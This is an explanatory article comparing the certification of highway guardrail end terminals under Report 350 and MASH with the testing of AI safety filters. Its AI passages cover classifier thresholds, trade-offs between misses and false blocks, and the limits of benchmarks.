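# Highway crash barriers and AI filters: how safety devices pass certification and still cause harm

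## What do a highway barrier and an AI filter do, and what does passing a test mean?

A highway guardrail is a steel rail on posts along the edge of a road. It keeps out-of-control cars from hitting something more dangerous. An AI filter is software that inspects the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and blocks or flags some of them, such as a request for help with building a weapon. The comparison comes from developers, who often call these filters "guardrails" too. Engineers test both before other people rely on them. Both can also do harm, because people can be injured when their car hits the rail, and a filter can block a legitimate question.

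### The rail and its end

A car that leaves the road is safest if it can roll to a stop on open ground, but often there is none. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guardrail 101* lists steep embankments, trees, bridge piers, retaining walls and utility poles as common roadside hazards. Where a highway department can't remove these, it puts up a guardrail, which is also an obstacle, provided that hitting the rail would be less severe than hitting what is behind it.

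In 2014, 17,791 people in the United States died in crashes where a vehicle left the roadway, 54 percent of all traffic deaths. These figures come from *Highway Safety* (2016), a review of roadside equipment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The long side of a guardrail, called its face, runs parallel to the road and pushes a sliding car back toward the lane. A bare steel end pointing at traffic would be a hazard, so manufacturers make guardrail end terminals ("terminals" for short), devices that fit on the end of the rail and should make a crash into it survivable. On one common type, a heavy steel head slides along the rail when a car hits it straight on, flattening the rail and absorbing the car's energy. If the car hits at an angle, the terminal swings aside and the car passes behind the rail, which engineers call gating.

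Few road deaths involve terminals, the ends of guardrails. According to *Guardrail Basics*, a page by the U.S. Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), crashes of cars and light trucks into guardrail ends accounted for 0.2 percent of the 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or roughly 65 people. Crashes into guardrail faces accounted for another 0.6 percent.

### Who writes the tests, runs them and buys the devices

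Someone who hears that a terminal "passed" might picture a federal inspector with a stamp. The American arrangement is looser than that.

The states write the tests through the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which represents the highway departments of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. FHWA has a nonvoting seat on its committees. AASHTO published the Manual for Assessing Safety Hardware (MASH) in 2009 and revised it in 2016. MASH replaced National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP) Report 350, a set of guidelines from 1993. Each document contains a test matrix, which is a fixed list of the vehicles, speeds, angles and impact points for each kind of device, and criteria for judging the result. Iowa's transportation department summarizes the MASH criteria as whether the structure behaves as intended, how much risk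 the occupants face, and where the vehicle goes afterwards.

Crash-test laboratories run the tests. GAO counted nine accredited ones in the United States in 2016. Three were independent, three belonged to universities, two belonged to companies that develop roadside hardware, and one belonged to a state transportation department. Six of the nine could therefore test products designed by colleagues in the same parent organization. One lab told GAO that a full-scale test can cost about $55,000, which gives sponsors a reason to run as few as possible.

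The lab also decides whether the device passed, which sometimes requires engineering judgment. Eight of the nine labs told GAO that at least a small minority of tests called for such judgment, and one put the share as high as 30 percent. Officials at one lab described a test in which a post sliced holes in the floor of the vehicle. They called the test a failure, though in their view the manual did not specify whether holes in the floor count as a failure.

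GAO found the labs' work thorough and well documented, but objected that nobody independent checked their verdicts. The system for cars is stricter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys vehicles from dealers, sends them to labs independent of the manufacturers, and decides itself whether they pass. GAO recommended some form of third-party verification for roadside hardware too. The Department of Transportation agreed, but the recommendation is still open ten years later. GAO reports that, as of April 2026, FHWA planned to take it up once AASHTO had finished updating the manual.

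After lab testing, a developer can ask FHWA for an eligibility letter, which confirms that states may buy the device with federal money. The developer sends FHWA the test reports, drawings and videos. FHWA's *Requesting Letter for Federal-Aid Reimbursement Eligibility of Safety Hardware Devices* (2017) requires the developer to run every test that MASH recommends for the device, and an accredited lab to certify that the results meet the criteria. The lab and its staff must also disclose any financial interests in the product. FHWA reviews these documents and can later revoke the letter if the testing proves flawed or a safety problem emerges on the road.

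A state can install a device without the letter and still get federal money for it. GAO found that many state and federal highway officials believed otherwise. Four states had no documented crash-test requirement of their own because they thought FHWA had one, but FHWA had only a policy that it had never turned into a regulation. The confusion is understandable, since FHWA itself later wrote in a brochure that hardware on the main national network must have passed crash tests to be eligible for federal funding. By 2018, every state had a written policy requiring crash-tested hardware.

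States buy the devices and make the final choice. In GAO's survey, 38 of the 44 states that answered kept lists of approved products for contractors to choose from, and in 32 of those 38, every listed device had an eligibility letter. So the letter was nearly a requirement in practice, although it is officially optional. States can also set stricter terms. Since February 2018, Texas has accepted only terminals tested to the 2016 edition of MASH for new permanent installations, according to TxDOT's *Roadside Safety Hardware Crash Criteria*.

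So the state relies on the letter, FHWA relies on the lab, and the lab relies on the manual. If the manual leaves out a type of crash, no later step is designed to catch the omission before the device is on the road.

### What an AI filter does

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train most of these models to refuse certain requests, and they also tend to add separate filters, which can sit in several places around the model.

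An input filter checks the user's request before the model receives it. This saves computation because a blocked request never reaches the model, but the filter can check only the question, and a harmless-looking question can get a dangerous answer. An output filter checks the answer before the user receives it. Many products use both, including Sentinel, a service that Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech) offers for public-sector AI. GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* lists data leakage and toxic language among the problems Sentinel addresses. The newest use of filters is around agents, which are models that use tools to run code, send email or change files. The filter inspects each tool call, the model's instruction to a tool, before the tool carries it out. Blocking a bad call might prevent damage such as the loss of a company's database.

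The simplest filter is a list of banned words. More capable ones are classifiers, programs that have learned from labelled examples to tell harmful text from legitimate text. Some classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained for the job. A classifier typically gives text a score, say between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that the text looks more like the harmful examples. Somebody has to pick a threshold, and the software blocks whatever scores at or above it. A request that scores 0.62 is blocked if the threshold is 0.5 but goes through if the threshold is 0.8.

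Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A miss is harmful content that the filter lets through, and a false block is legitimate content that it stops. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones in a day. The counts below are made up, but they show the trade:

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through (misses) | Legitimate, let through | Legitimate, blocked (false blocks) |
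|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 9,800 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 9,950 | 50 |

Each row is an operating point, the threshold at which someone runs the filter. On given data, the threshold fixes the rates of misses and false blocks. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 blocks 150 fewer legitimate users and lets through 20 more harmful requests. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other without making this filter better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

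The share of a filter's blocks that are correct depends on the mix of requests it receives. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly stops 2 percent of legitimate ones. On a day with 100 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, it blocks 290 requests, of which 200, or about 69 percent, are legitimate. If a developer tests the same filter on a balanced set of 100 requests of each kind, the same rates give 90 correct blocks and only 2 false ones. A customer who has read only the balanced result would not expect most of the blocked requests to be legitimate.

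To test filters, researchers publish benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled examples, and developers report how their filters score on them. But filters have no equivalent of the federal eligibility letter. No US agency offers even an optional review that checks a filter's test results against an agreed list and ends in a published letter that buyers can look up. A company choosing a filter has the benchmarks, the developer's reports and any testing it does itself.

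### Three things "it passed" can mean

Suppose a manufacturer announces that its terminal passed, or a developer that its filter did. What has a listener learned?

Passing a test means, at a minimum, that the device met fixed criteria in listed conditions. The U.S. Department of Transportation considers a barrier "crashworthy" if it meets the criteria in effect for that type of device at the time of the test, so new criteria can change the result for an unchanged barrier. In 2010, the research program behind Report 350 used the newer MASH guidelines to test hardware that complied with the old ones. According to GAO, the hardware failed 6 of the 21 tests.

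A driver probably takes a pass to mean the broader claim that the device will work in use. Getting from the test result to that claim requires assuming that the device on the road matches the one in the lab, that a crew installed and maintained it properly, and that real crashes are enough like the test crashes. Highway officials are fairly open that the last assumption is shaky. The standard high-speed tests run at 62 miles per hour, and the Department of Transportation warns that a guardrail may not work as well when a car hits it faster than that. Iowa DOT explains that test developers look for conditions that cover a high percentage of possible crashes without making devices unreasonably expensive, and that designers don't build devices for every possible condition. FHWA's *Open Letter* (2017) told the industry that laboratory tests cannot account for every situation drivers may meet,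 and urged states to study how their hardware performs on real roads.

AI filters need the same sort of assumption, that users will write the way the benchmark's examples do. IAPP's *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an article for privacy and governance professionals, gives reason to doubt this. It argues that guardrails catch obvious problems but often miss ones that depend on context, such as medical guidance that is wrong but sounds plausible. Such guidance might contain no word that any list bans. The article relies on examples and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is easy to believe.

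A highway department with a budget also needs to know whether the device does more good than harm. That means comparing it with another terminal, or with no guardrail at all, and a crash test only shows what happens when a car hits the terminal being tested. There is good evidence that barriers in general help. FHWA cites research in which barriers in the medians of rural four-lane freeways cut cross-median crashes by 97 percent. But that figure leaves out people hurt by hitting the barrier itself, and it doesn't show whether one model of terminal is safer than another.

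A device can also work as designed and still fail this comparison. A guardrail in front of a flat, empty field adds an obstacle that cars can hit without protecting them from anything. Similarly, a filter with a 2 percent rate of false blocks mostly inconveniences honest people if almost nobody tries to misuse the service. Whether blocking 90 harmful requests justifies 200 false blocks depends on what those requests were. If the harmful ones were for nerve gas recipes, blocking them easily justifies annoying 200 users. If they were for rude jokes, and some of the false blocks were people asking how much of a medicine is an overdose, the filter is probably doing damage.

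Passing the test supports only the claim that the device met fixed criteria. FHWA states in *Reduce Crash Severity* that an eligibility letter "does not establish approval, certification or endorsement of the device". But a state that requires the letter for its approved list, or a company that buys a filter because of a benchmark score, is acting as though the test also supported the larger claims. Those claims are often true, and most guardrails work for most drivers. It is harder to explain how a device can meet every criterion and then fail in use, or do more harm than good.

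## How can a barrier hurt the people it protects?

Engineers have redesigned guardrail ends several times since the 1950s, and the early redesigns mostly swapped one way of hurting people for another.

### Spearing, launching and spearing again

Before the 1950s, many guardrails ended in a bent piece of sheet metal that covered the tip. The rail often pierced cars that hit these blunt ends, according to *Safety Analysis of Extruding W-Beam Guardrail Terminal Crashes*, a 2015 report by FHWA and AASHTO. The blunt ends also anchored the rail poorly. A guardrail has to pull tight to turn a car back toward the road, and it can't do that if its end comes loose. A car that hit within about 30 feet of a blunt end could break through and continue into the tree or bridge pier behind the rail.

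The next design fixed both problems. Engineers twisted the last stretch of rail, sloped it down to the ground and anchored it there, so no exposed tip could spear anyone. But according to *Maryland Turned-Down Guardrail Terminal*, tests by the California Division of Highways and the Southwest Research Institute in the late 1960s indicated that a turned-down end could act as a ramp, launching a car and rolling it over. Maryland began using turned-down ends at about the same time and kept using them. Rollovers are dangerous even at low speed, because people without seat belts can fall partly or fully out of the car, which can then crush them.

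In a June 1990 memo, *W-Beam Guard Rail End Terminals*, FHWA warned its regional offices that the poorer turned-down designs would make almost any car or pickup vault or roll. On fast roads, some vehicles had flown off the rail directly into the obstacle it was meant to keep them from hitting. FHWA advised against putting new turned-down ends on fast, busy roads but still allowed them on slow or quiet ones.

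Texas used turned-down guardrail ends almost exclusively, so its highway department asked for a study of crashes into them. In *An Analysis of Accidents on Turned Down Guardrail Ends*, Griffin (1991) reviewed police reports on all the fatal guardrail crashes on state-run highways in 1989 and a quarter of the nonfatal ones. In nonfatal crashes, 36 percent of vehicles that hit a turned-down end overturned, compared with 12 percent of those that hit the rail elsewhere. There were 5.84 deaths per 100 crashes into the ends and 1.90 per 100 crashes elsewhere on the rail. Incapacitating injuries, however, were about equally common per crash in both groups.

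Some of the gap in deaths might come from the drivers, since a sleeping driver doesn't brake. In nonfatal single-vehicle crashes, one in five drivers who hit a turned-down end was tired or asleep, compared with one in 12 of those who hit another part of the rail. Griffin also couldn't compare turned-down ends with another type, because Texas had effectively no others. But the ramp is probably the main cause of the rollovers. In single-vehicle crashes, 39 percent of passenger cars that hit the ends overturned, compared with 8 percent of those that hit elsewhere on the rail, and crash tests had produced the same kind of rollover with no tired drivers involved.

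Some engineers tried to keep the cheap turned-down end but stop it from acting as a ramp. *Eliminating Vehicle Rollovers on Turned-Down Guardrail Terminals* describes removing the bolts from the first five posts, so that the rail drops to the ground when a tire or bumper pushes down on it. Kentucky developed its own weakened version, which cut rollovers substantially.

The Breakaway Cable Terminal (BCT) was the first design meant to anchor the rail without spearing cars or rolling them. A steel cable from the bottom of the first post held the rail in place. The posts were weak enough to snap, and the end of the rail curved away from the road, so that a car hitting it would break through. In crash tests in the early 1970s, this worked well for large passenger cars. But Americans had started buying smaller cars, and when engineers later tested the BCT with subcompacts, the rail tended to spear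 them. This was probably because a light car has less momentum to snap the post and bend the rail out of its way.

### How an extruding terminal works

In the 1980s, engineers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute designed the ET-2000, a terminal meant to absorb a car's energy. FHWA accepted it in 1989. The institute's *ET Plus® Development History* explains the mechanism, but it is a developer's account of its own product.

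The rail is a long strip of steel with a W-shaped cross-section, and this shape makes it stiff. A steel head fits over the end, with a flat plate facing traffic. In a head-on crash, the following happens:

1. The car hits the plate and pushes the head along the rail. Guide channels keep the head lined up.
2. Inside the head, the rail enters a throat that gets narrower. The throat squeezes the W flat.
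3. The head bends the flattened steel and pushes it out through a slot on the side away from traffic, so the rail curls away from the car. Engineers call this extrusion.
4. The posts break as the car and head reach them.
5. Flattening and bending steel takes energy, which comes from the car's motion, so the car slows down and may stop.

The first documented crash into an ET-2000 on a real road happened in March 1991 on Interstate 35 near Buda, Texas, and the driver walked away.

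Agent, Pigman and colleagues (1997) later studied a longer run of crashes in Kentucky in *Evaluation of the ET2000 Guardrail End Treatment*. They collected 34 collisions, nearly all on interstates and parkways, and could judge the terminal's performance in 33. They rated it proper in 30. When cars hit the end, the head extruded 11.3 feet of rail on average, and one large truck pushed it almost 90 feet. The vehicle overturned in two of the three failures. In the third, the car spun and the rail bent into the passenger compartment.

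These ratings are less reassuring than they look because Agent and colleagues mostly judged whether the terminal worked as designed, not whether anyone got hurt. That approach is reasonable, since an unbelted driver can die even when the terminal works properly. But in their small sample, three of the four crashes with an incapacitating injury count as proper performance. The two rollovers count as failures, although one injured nobody and the other caused only a possible injury.

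Extrusion depends on the car pushing roughly along the line of the rail. According to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, cars more commonly arrive at an angle. The rail then bends to form a hinge and the terminal gates, letting the car through. This usually absorbs much less energy than a head-on crash does, so the car may still be going fast.

Gating is therefore safe only if the ground behind the rail is safe. FHWA's *FAQs*, a set of answers for highway engineers, recommends a clear run-out area behind every terminal, including the energy-absorbing ones. A car that leaves the road just before the terminal and misses it needs the same space. If there is a ditch or a row of trees there, the terminal can gate as designed and the car can still run into it.

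Telescoping terminals absorb energy without flattening the rail. The car pushes the front panel of the rail back over the panel behind it, like the sections of a hand-held telescope, and the parts resist as they slide. The design works only if the panels stay lined up and keep sliding. If they jam, the car is up against stiff steel again. The X-Lite, a telescoping terminal, and the ET-Plus, the successor to the ET-2000, were both later involved in disputes over deaths.

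### Soft for the small car, firm for the pickup

Any terminal that slows cars down has to work for vehicles of very different weights. FHWA describes the goal as a terminal "soft" enough not to stop a small car too abruptly and "firm" enough to stop a large one. These aims conflict because the same force slows a light car more abruptly than a heavy one.

A moving vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. Report 350's test vehicles include a 2,000 kg pickup and an 820 kg small car. At 100 km/h (62 mph), or 27.8 meters per second, the pickup has about 772 kilojoules of kinetic energy and the car about 316. If the terminal resists with a constant force, a vehicle's stopping distance is its energy divided by that force, and its deceleration is the force divided by its mass. The small car's deceleration is therefore 2.4 times the pickup's, because the pickup has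 2.4 times the mass.

The forces in this table are invented, and 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity:

| Resisting force | Small car (820 kg) | Pickup (2,000 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kilonewtons | 3.7 g, stops in 10.5 m | 1.5 g, stops in 25.7 m |
| 60 kilonewtons | 7.5 g, stops in 5.3 m | 3.1 g, stops in 12.9 m |
| 120 kilonewtons | 14.9 g, stops in 2.6 m | 6.1 g, stops in 6.4 m |

Kentucky's ET-2000 installations were 50 feet long, or about 15 meters. With a stopping force of 30 kilonewtons, the small car stops fairly gently, but the pickup runs more than 10 meters past the end of the terminal. At 120 kilonewtons, the pickup stops quickly, but the small car stops hard enough to hurt the people inside. Stopping the pickup in exactly 50 feet takes about 51 kilonewtons, which slows the small car at 6.3 g.

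A designer might suit the terminal to the two vehicles in the calculation by making it soft at first and stiff further along. Suppose it resists with 30 kilonewtons for the first 10.5 meters, enough to stop the small car at 3.7 g, and then with 97 kilonewtons, enough to stop the pickup by the 50-foot mark at 4.9 g. Both vehicles now stay below 6.3 g. But a 1,000 kg car, which falls between them in weight, would reach the stiff part still going about 42 km/h and then slow at nearly 10 g, a harder stop than either of the other two.

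In real terminals, the force isn't constant, and the car takes a separate jolt at the start, when it sets the heavy steel head moving. This jolt is also worse for a light car. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute reports that its engineers made the ET-Plus head lighter for this reason, and extended the plate to suit both small cars and taller pickups.

### Why the old ends are still there

Old designs can stay on the road after a new one is introduced. *Statistical In-Service Safety Performance Evaluation of Guardrail End Treatments* (Chitturi, Bremer and colleagues, 2017) gives a best estimate of 3,953 turned-down ends on Wisconsin's state-maintained roads in 2015, about one in six of all the ends, and 1,347 BCTs. Cost must be part of the reason they remain. In Kentucky a BCT cost $498 on average and an ET-2000 cost $2,783, and Agent and colleagues concluded that the ET-2000 was too expensive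 to justify using on every type of road.

It is also unclear how much safer the newer ends are in practice. In the Wisconsin crashes from 2005 to 2013, 27 of 203 hits on turned-down ends (13 percent) killed or incapacitated someone. For the Sequential Kinking Terminal, a newer energy-absorbing design, the figure was 39 of 407 (10 percent). With so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance. The comparison might also make the turned-down ends look safer than they are, if Wisconsin followed FHWA's advice and kept them mostly on slower or quieter roads.

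### When is a guardrail worth hitting?

A few states have to call their barriers "guiderail" because courts have ruled that steel beams can guide a car but can't guard people from all injuries. Since a rail can itself injure people, it has to be less dangerous than the hazard it shields them from.

For embankments, California turns this rule into a chart of height and slope. Caltrans (2009), the state's transportation department, describes a line on the chart called the Equal Severity Curve, along which going down the embankment is about as severe as an average crash into a barrier. On the more dangerous side of the line, the average barrier crash is less severe than going down the embankment.

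Applying the rule requires some idea of how dangerous it is to hit a guardrail. North Carolina has some of the best figures because its records separate guardrail ends from faces. From 2000 to 2013, 2.3 percent of crashes in which a guardrail end did the most harm killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 0.6 percent of those in which the face did. The share of crashes that were fatal was 0.6 percent for ends and 0.2 percent for faces. Most crashes of both kinds damaged only property.

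A guardrail can do more harm overall even when each crash into it is much milder, because it is a bigger target than most of the things it shields and stands closer to traffic. FHWA notes that when Sweden and Britain put cable barriers close to traffic, more vehicles hit them. Suppose that 100 cars run off the road beside a mild slope. Ninety recover and ten crash, and 4 percent of those crashes are serious, which makes 0.4 serious crashes on average. With a guardrail in place, suppose 80 of the 100 cars hit it. Even if all 80 hit the face, North Carolina's rate of 0.6 percent gives 0.48 serious crashes, slightly more than without the rail. If the slope were a cliff, and 20 cars went over it and half of those falls were serious, the rail would clearly be worth it.

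Nationally, from 2009 to 2013, an average of 63 people a year died in crashes of cars and light trucks where a guardrail end was the most harmful event, and 194 where it was the guardrail's face. Other fixed objects, such as trees and utility poles, killed 5,587 a year, and rollovers off the road killed 4,397. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), the newest count, attributes 101 deaths in 2024 to guardrail ends, 785 to traffic barriers excluding those ends, and 3,456 to trees. The 101 deaths aren't limited to cars and light trucks, so they don't show that guardrail ends have become deadlier since 2013.

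These figures count deaths by the most harmful event in each crash. If a car hits a terminal, passes through it, runs down a bank and rolls over, killing the driver, the rollover is the most harmful event and the death isn't counted against the guardrail. Officials also record the first harmful event, and by that measure guardrail ends were involved in 132 deaths a year from 2009 to 2013, about twice as many. Neither figure is an exact count of the people killed by terminals, because the lower one can miss deaths after a bad terminal sent a car out of control, and the higher one can include deaths that had little to do with the terminal.

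Deaths in crashes where a guardrail was the most harmful event fell by 53 percent between 1979 and 2013, while all road deaths fell by 36 percent. Better hardware is plausibly part of the reason, but the cars and the number of guardrails also changed, and the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

The totals also can't show how many people guardrails have saved. A driver who scrapes along a rail and drives home may not appear in any database. Iowa estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its guardrail crashes go unreported. Griffin thought minor scrapes along the face were especially likely to be missed. If so, the true serious-injury rate for faces is lower than the recorded one. Even a complete record of crashes wouldn't show what would have happened without the rail. Comparing the totals with deaths from trees doesn't help either, because the 34-fold difference in 2024 partly reflects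 how many more trees there are than guardrail ends. To estimate lives saved, researchers have to compare similar stretches of road with and without a barrier, or the same stretch before and after one is installed, and count every serious crash, including those into the barrier.

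## What does a crash-test programme cover, and what does it leave out?

A new terminal has no crash record, so engineers first judge it by a few staged crashes. On the road, vehicles hit terminals at every speed and angle, on good and bad ground. Staging every combination would cost too much, so the test manual's writers choose a few to represent the rest.

### Choosing the crashes

The first American guidelines, in 1962, fitted on one page and listed one test vehicle and six test conditions. By 1993 they had grown to the 132 pages of the Transportation Research Board's *Recommended Procedures for the Safety Performance Evaluation of Highway Features*, known as Report 350, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Summary of NCHRP Report 350*. The institute, which had designed the ET-2000, led the team that drafted Report 350.

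The drafters aimed for "worst practical conditions", crashes harsher than most but not so harsh that nobody could afford a device that passes. MASH follows the same idea. According to Iowa DOT, MASH tests for high-speed roads start from the 85th-percentile speed and angle of real run-off-road crashes, about 62 mph and 25 degrees. About 85 percent of those crashes happen at or below that speed, and about 85 percent at or below that angle.

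MASH uses a small car of 2,420 pounds (1,100 kg) and a pickup of 5,000 pounds (2,270 kg), which are at the 5th and 95th percentiles of weight in the vehicle fleet.

The lab also has to choose where the vehicle hits the device. It looks for the critical impact point, where the device seems most likely to fail. A device can have more than one. On a bridge rail with a joint between two posts, one point puts the most load on the joint and another is the most likely to snag a wheel. Report 350 had no formula for finding the critical point for an angled hit partway along a gating terminal, so labs had to rely on experience with similar devices, computer simulation and judgment, or else aim for the middle.

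Cost and engineering also limit what the manuals require. The Transportation Research Board thought tests with a tiny 700 kg car were desirable but made them optional, partly because few people drove such cars and partly because nobody knew whether any device could pass. It describes the pass criteria as following a "state-of-the-possible" philosophy, meaning they are stricter where technology and money allow.

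### What the percentiles imply

The tests cover a crash only if its speed and angle are both within the 85th-percentile limits. If speed and angle were independent, that would be about 72 percent of crashes (0.85 × 0.85) rather than 85 percent.

Impact speed and angle probably aren't independent, because tires limit how sharply a fast car can turn. Suppose a car is driving parallel to a guardrail 6 meters away, and the driver suddenly steers toward it as hard as the tires allow. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, roughly that of a dry road, a car going 100 km/h follows a circle with a radius of about 112 meters and reaches the rail at about 19 degrees. At 60 km/h, the radius is about 40 meters and the angle is about 32 degrees. This suggests that the fastest crashes tend to be shallower, but some reckless drivers may crash at both high speed and a sharp angle.

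Whichever effect is stronger, between 70 and 85 percent of crashes are inside the test limits. Fifteen percent of crashes are above the test speed and 15 percent are above the test angle. If no crash is above both, 30 percent are outside the limits and 70 percent inside. If the same 15 percent are above both, 85 percent are inside.

Including weight lowers the bottom of that range. Ninety percent of vehicles are between the 5th and 95th percentiles for weight, so if crashes involve a typical mix of vehicles, between 60 and 85 percent of crashes are within all three limits. If the three factors are independent, the figure is 65 percent.

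A crash within the limits isn't necessarily safe. Harm often doesn't grow steadily with speed, angle and weight, so a device that handles the extremes may still fail between them. The Transportation Research Board notes that for most sign supports, a small car at 35 km/h is a harder test than the same car at 100 km/h, since the slower car may not have enough energy to break the post.

In crash tests of terminals, shallow hits have been more likely than sharp ones to produce results that would mean serious injury, according to Iowa DOT. This is one reason the end-on tests use angles of 15 degrees or less, instead of the 25 degrees used for the face of a rail.

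### Four crashes into the end of a rail

Report 350 recommends up to seven tests for a gating terminal on a high-speed road. In four of them, the vehicle hits the end of the terminal at a nominal 100 km/h (62 mph). MASH kept these four tests but changed the vehicles and some of the angles:

| Test | Vehicle, Report 350 | Vehicle, MASH | Angle, Report 350 | Angle, MASH | Part of the vehicle that hits |
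|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 820 kg car | 1,100 kg car | 0° | 0° | A quarter of its width from the center |
| 31 | 2,000 kg pickup | 2,270 kg pickup | 0° | 0° | Center |
| 32 | 820 kg car | 1,100 kg car | 15° | 5–15° | Center |
| 33 | 2,000 kg pickup | 2,270 kg pickup | 15° | 5–15° | Center |

The off-center hit in test 30 makes the small car spin, and the lab chooses the side that puts the occupants at greater risk. Test 31 shows whether an energy-absorbing terminal can stop a heavy vehicle. The MASH pickup has about 876 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 100 km/h, 13.5 percent more than the pickup in Report 350.

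Tests 32 and 33 show what happens to a vehicle and its occupants when the vehicle hits the device at an angle. Report 350 allowed developers to skip both tests if an engineering analysis showed, with high confidence, that they would be milder than tests 30 and 31. It cited the BCT, the breakaway terminal that later speared small cars, as a device for which this was probably true.

MASH made tests 32 and 33 more demanding for gating terminals by requiring the lab to use the angle between 5 and 15 degrees that gives the worst readings for the occupants. A terminal that passes at 15 degrees, where the rail may fold aside easily, could plausibly have trouble at 5 degrees, where the vehicle pushes mostly along the rail but not quite straight.

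MASH also added test 38, a head-on test with a mid-weight vehicle, a 1,500 kg sedan. But it recommends skipping this test if measurements from the pickup in test 31 predict that the sedan would pass. That prediction covers how abruptly the sedan would stop, but not whether its lower nose would hit the terminal in the same way as the pickup's.

The remaining tests cover hits along the side of the terminal and hits by vehicles travelling in the opposite direction. A terminal normally has to pass each test only once, although the Transportation Research Board acknowledges that crash tests are hard to replicate, because labs can't control the conditions exactly and parts crush and break somewhat randomly. A terminal that failed a particular test one time in five would still have an 80 percent chance of passing it on the first try, so a weakness that appears in just one test could easily go undetected.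 A terminal that unreliable in all seven tests would have only a 21 percent chance of passing them all.

### What counts as a pass

Report 350 sets these criteria for end-on hits:

- **Structural adequacy:** The terminal may turn the vehicle away, let it through or stop it, provided that it does so in a controlled way.
- **Occupant risk:** The vehicle stays upright. No part of the terminal enters the passenger compartment, and the compartment isn't crushed enough to cause serious injury. Two numbers calculated from the vehicle's motion stay below fixed limits.
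- **Vehicle path:** The vehicle preferably doesn't end up in a neighboring traffic lane. It may end up behind the terminal.

The last criterion is sensible for a gating terminal, but it lets a terminal pass the test even when the vehicle goes through it at high speed.

The two numbers come from the flail-space model, which treats a front-seat occupant without a seat belt as a single point. When the car hits the terminal and slows down, the occupant keeps moving at the original speed until hitting the dashboard. The occupant's speed relative to the car at that moment is the occupant impact velocity. Report 350 sets a preferred limit of 9 meters per second and a maximum of 12 (about 27 mph). The model then assumes that the occupant stays against the dashboard and slows down with the car. The highest deceleration over any 10 milliseconds of this phase is the ridedown acceleration, with a preferred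 limit of 15 g and a maximum of 20 g.

In the model, the dashboard is 0.6 meters in front of the occupant. If the car slows at a constant rate, the occupant impact velocity is the square root of twice the deceleration times that distance. With a constant stopping force of 60 kilonewtons, the occupant of the 820 kg car in the earlier example hits the dashboard at 9.4 meters per second, which is acceptable but slightly above the preferred limit. At 120 kilonewtons, the speed is about 13 meters per second and the terminal fails the test, although the deceleration of 14.9 g is within both ridedown limits.

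Report 350 uses an imaginary occupant instead of a crash-test dummy partly because the best dummy available in 1993 was valid only for frontal crashes, and no dummy could accurately reproduce how a person moves forward and sideways at once. The Transportation Research Board also wanted to judge the barrier and not the car's airbags or padding, which differ between models. The report does call for a dummy or an equivalent weight in the small car, but mainly because the extra weight on one side affects the car's stability. The lab doesn't have to measure what happens to the dummy.

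### Does the imaginary occupant predict real injuries?

Researchers for the National Academies checked the model against real crashes of cars with event data recorders, which log how a car's speed changes during a crash. From these logs they calculated the occupant impact velocity and several alternative measures, then compared them with the injuries of the people in the front seats. They fitted statistical models to one set of crashes and tested the predictions on another. For frontal crashes, the two sets had 494 and 351 cases.

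The researchers tried to predict injuries that were moderate or worse, because the data contained too few serious injuries to model separately. They scored the predictions with the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes missed injuries more than false alarms. A model would score 0.60 if it flagged three quarters of the injured people and a third of all the people it flagged were injured.

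The flail-space model did about that well in frontal crashes. According to the National Academies, occupant impact velocity and ridedown acceleration together scored 0.60, the best result for injuries to the body as a whole. An alternative measure scored highest in side crashes, but only 0.42, and a different alternative scored highest in oblique crashes, with 0.61. No alternative consistently beat occupant impact velocity, and the researchers recommended keeping the flail-space model in MASH.

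That recommendation seems reasonable, but it only weakly supports the model as a measure of injury. The models that produced these scores could also use information such as the occupant's age and seat belt use, which a crash test of a terminal doesn't provide. For head and face injuries in frontal crashes, every measure was close to useless, scoring 0.02 or less.

The study also excluded rollovers, crashes that threw someone out of the car, and crashes that crushed the passenger compartment beyond the MASH limits. These exclusions make sense for checking a model that assumes an intact compartment. But spearing and rollover were the main dangers of the older guardrail ends, and a rail that spears the car can kill the driver even if the car slows down gently. In those crashes, safety depends on the other occupant-risk criteria.

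The evidence is stronger for one of those criteria, damage to the occupant compartment. Report 350 left the lab and the highway agency to judge whether the damage was dangerous, while MASH sets numerical limits for nine areas of the vehicle. In real crashes, the odds of injury for people on the struck side were 10 to 30 times higher when the damage exceeded at least one limit. Some of this increase is probably because violent crashes that crush cars also hurt people in other ways, but the researchers found good reason to keep the limits.

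The research behind MASH relied mainly on dummies of median size, so it is also unclear whether the criteria protect unusually small and large people. The Mid-America Transportation Center's *Advancing MASH Roadside Safety Design Standards (Year 4)* (2026) describes a project to find out, which started in June 2026 and should finish in May 2027.

### What the manuals leave untested

Some of the omissions were deliberate, and the manuals acknowledge them openly. In the required end-on tests, the vehicle points in the direction it is moving. The Transportation Research Board gives no assurance that a device passing these tests will work when a vehicle slides into it sideways, as one might after a driver swerves and loses control.

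A sideways hit is especially dangerous because a door offers much less protection than the front of a car. This was known when Report 350 was written. The few side-impact tests labs had run showed barriers and poles pushing deep into the passenger compartment, next to the occupant. Even so, the report put its side-impact procedure in an appendix and made it optional.

The FHWA and AASHTO task force that reviewed real terminal crashes in 2015 found that MASH covers shallow angles but still doesn't specifically address side impacts or hits on the front corner of a vehicle. Test 30 comes closest to a corner hit, but the impact point is only halfway from the center of the car to its edge. The task force recommended research on both kinds of crash.

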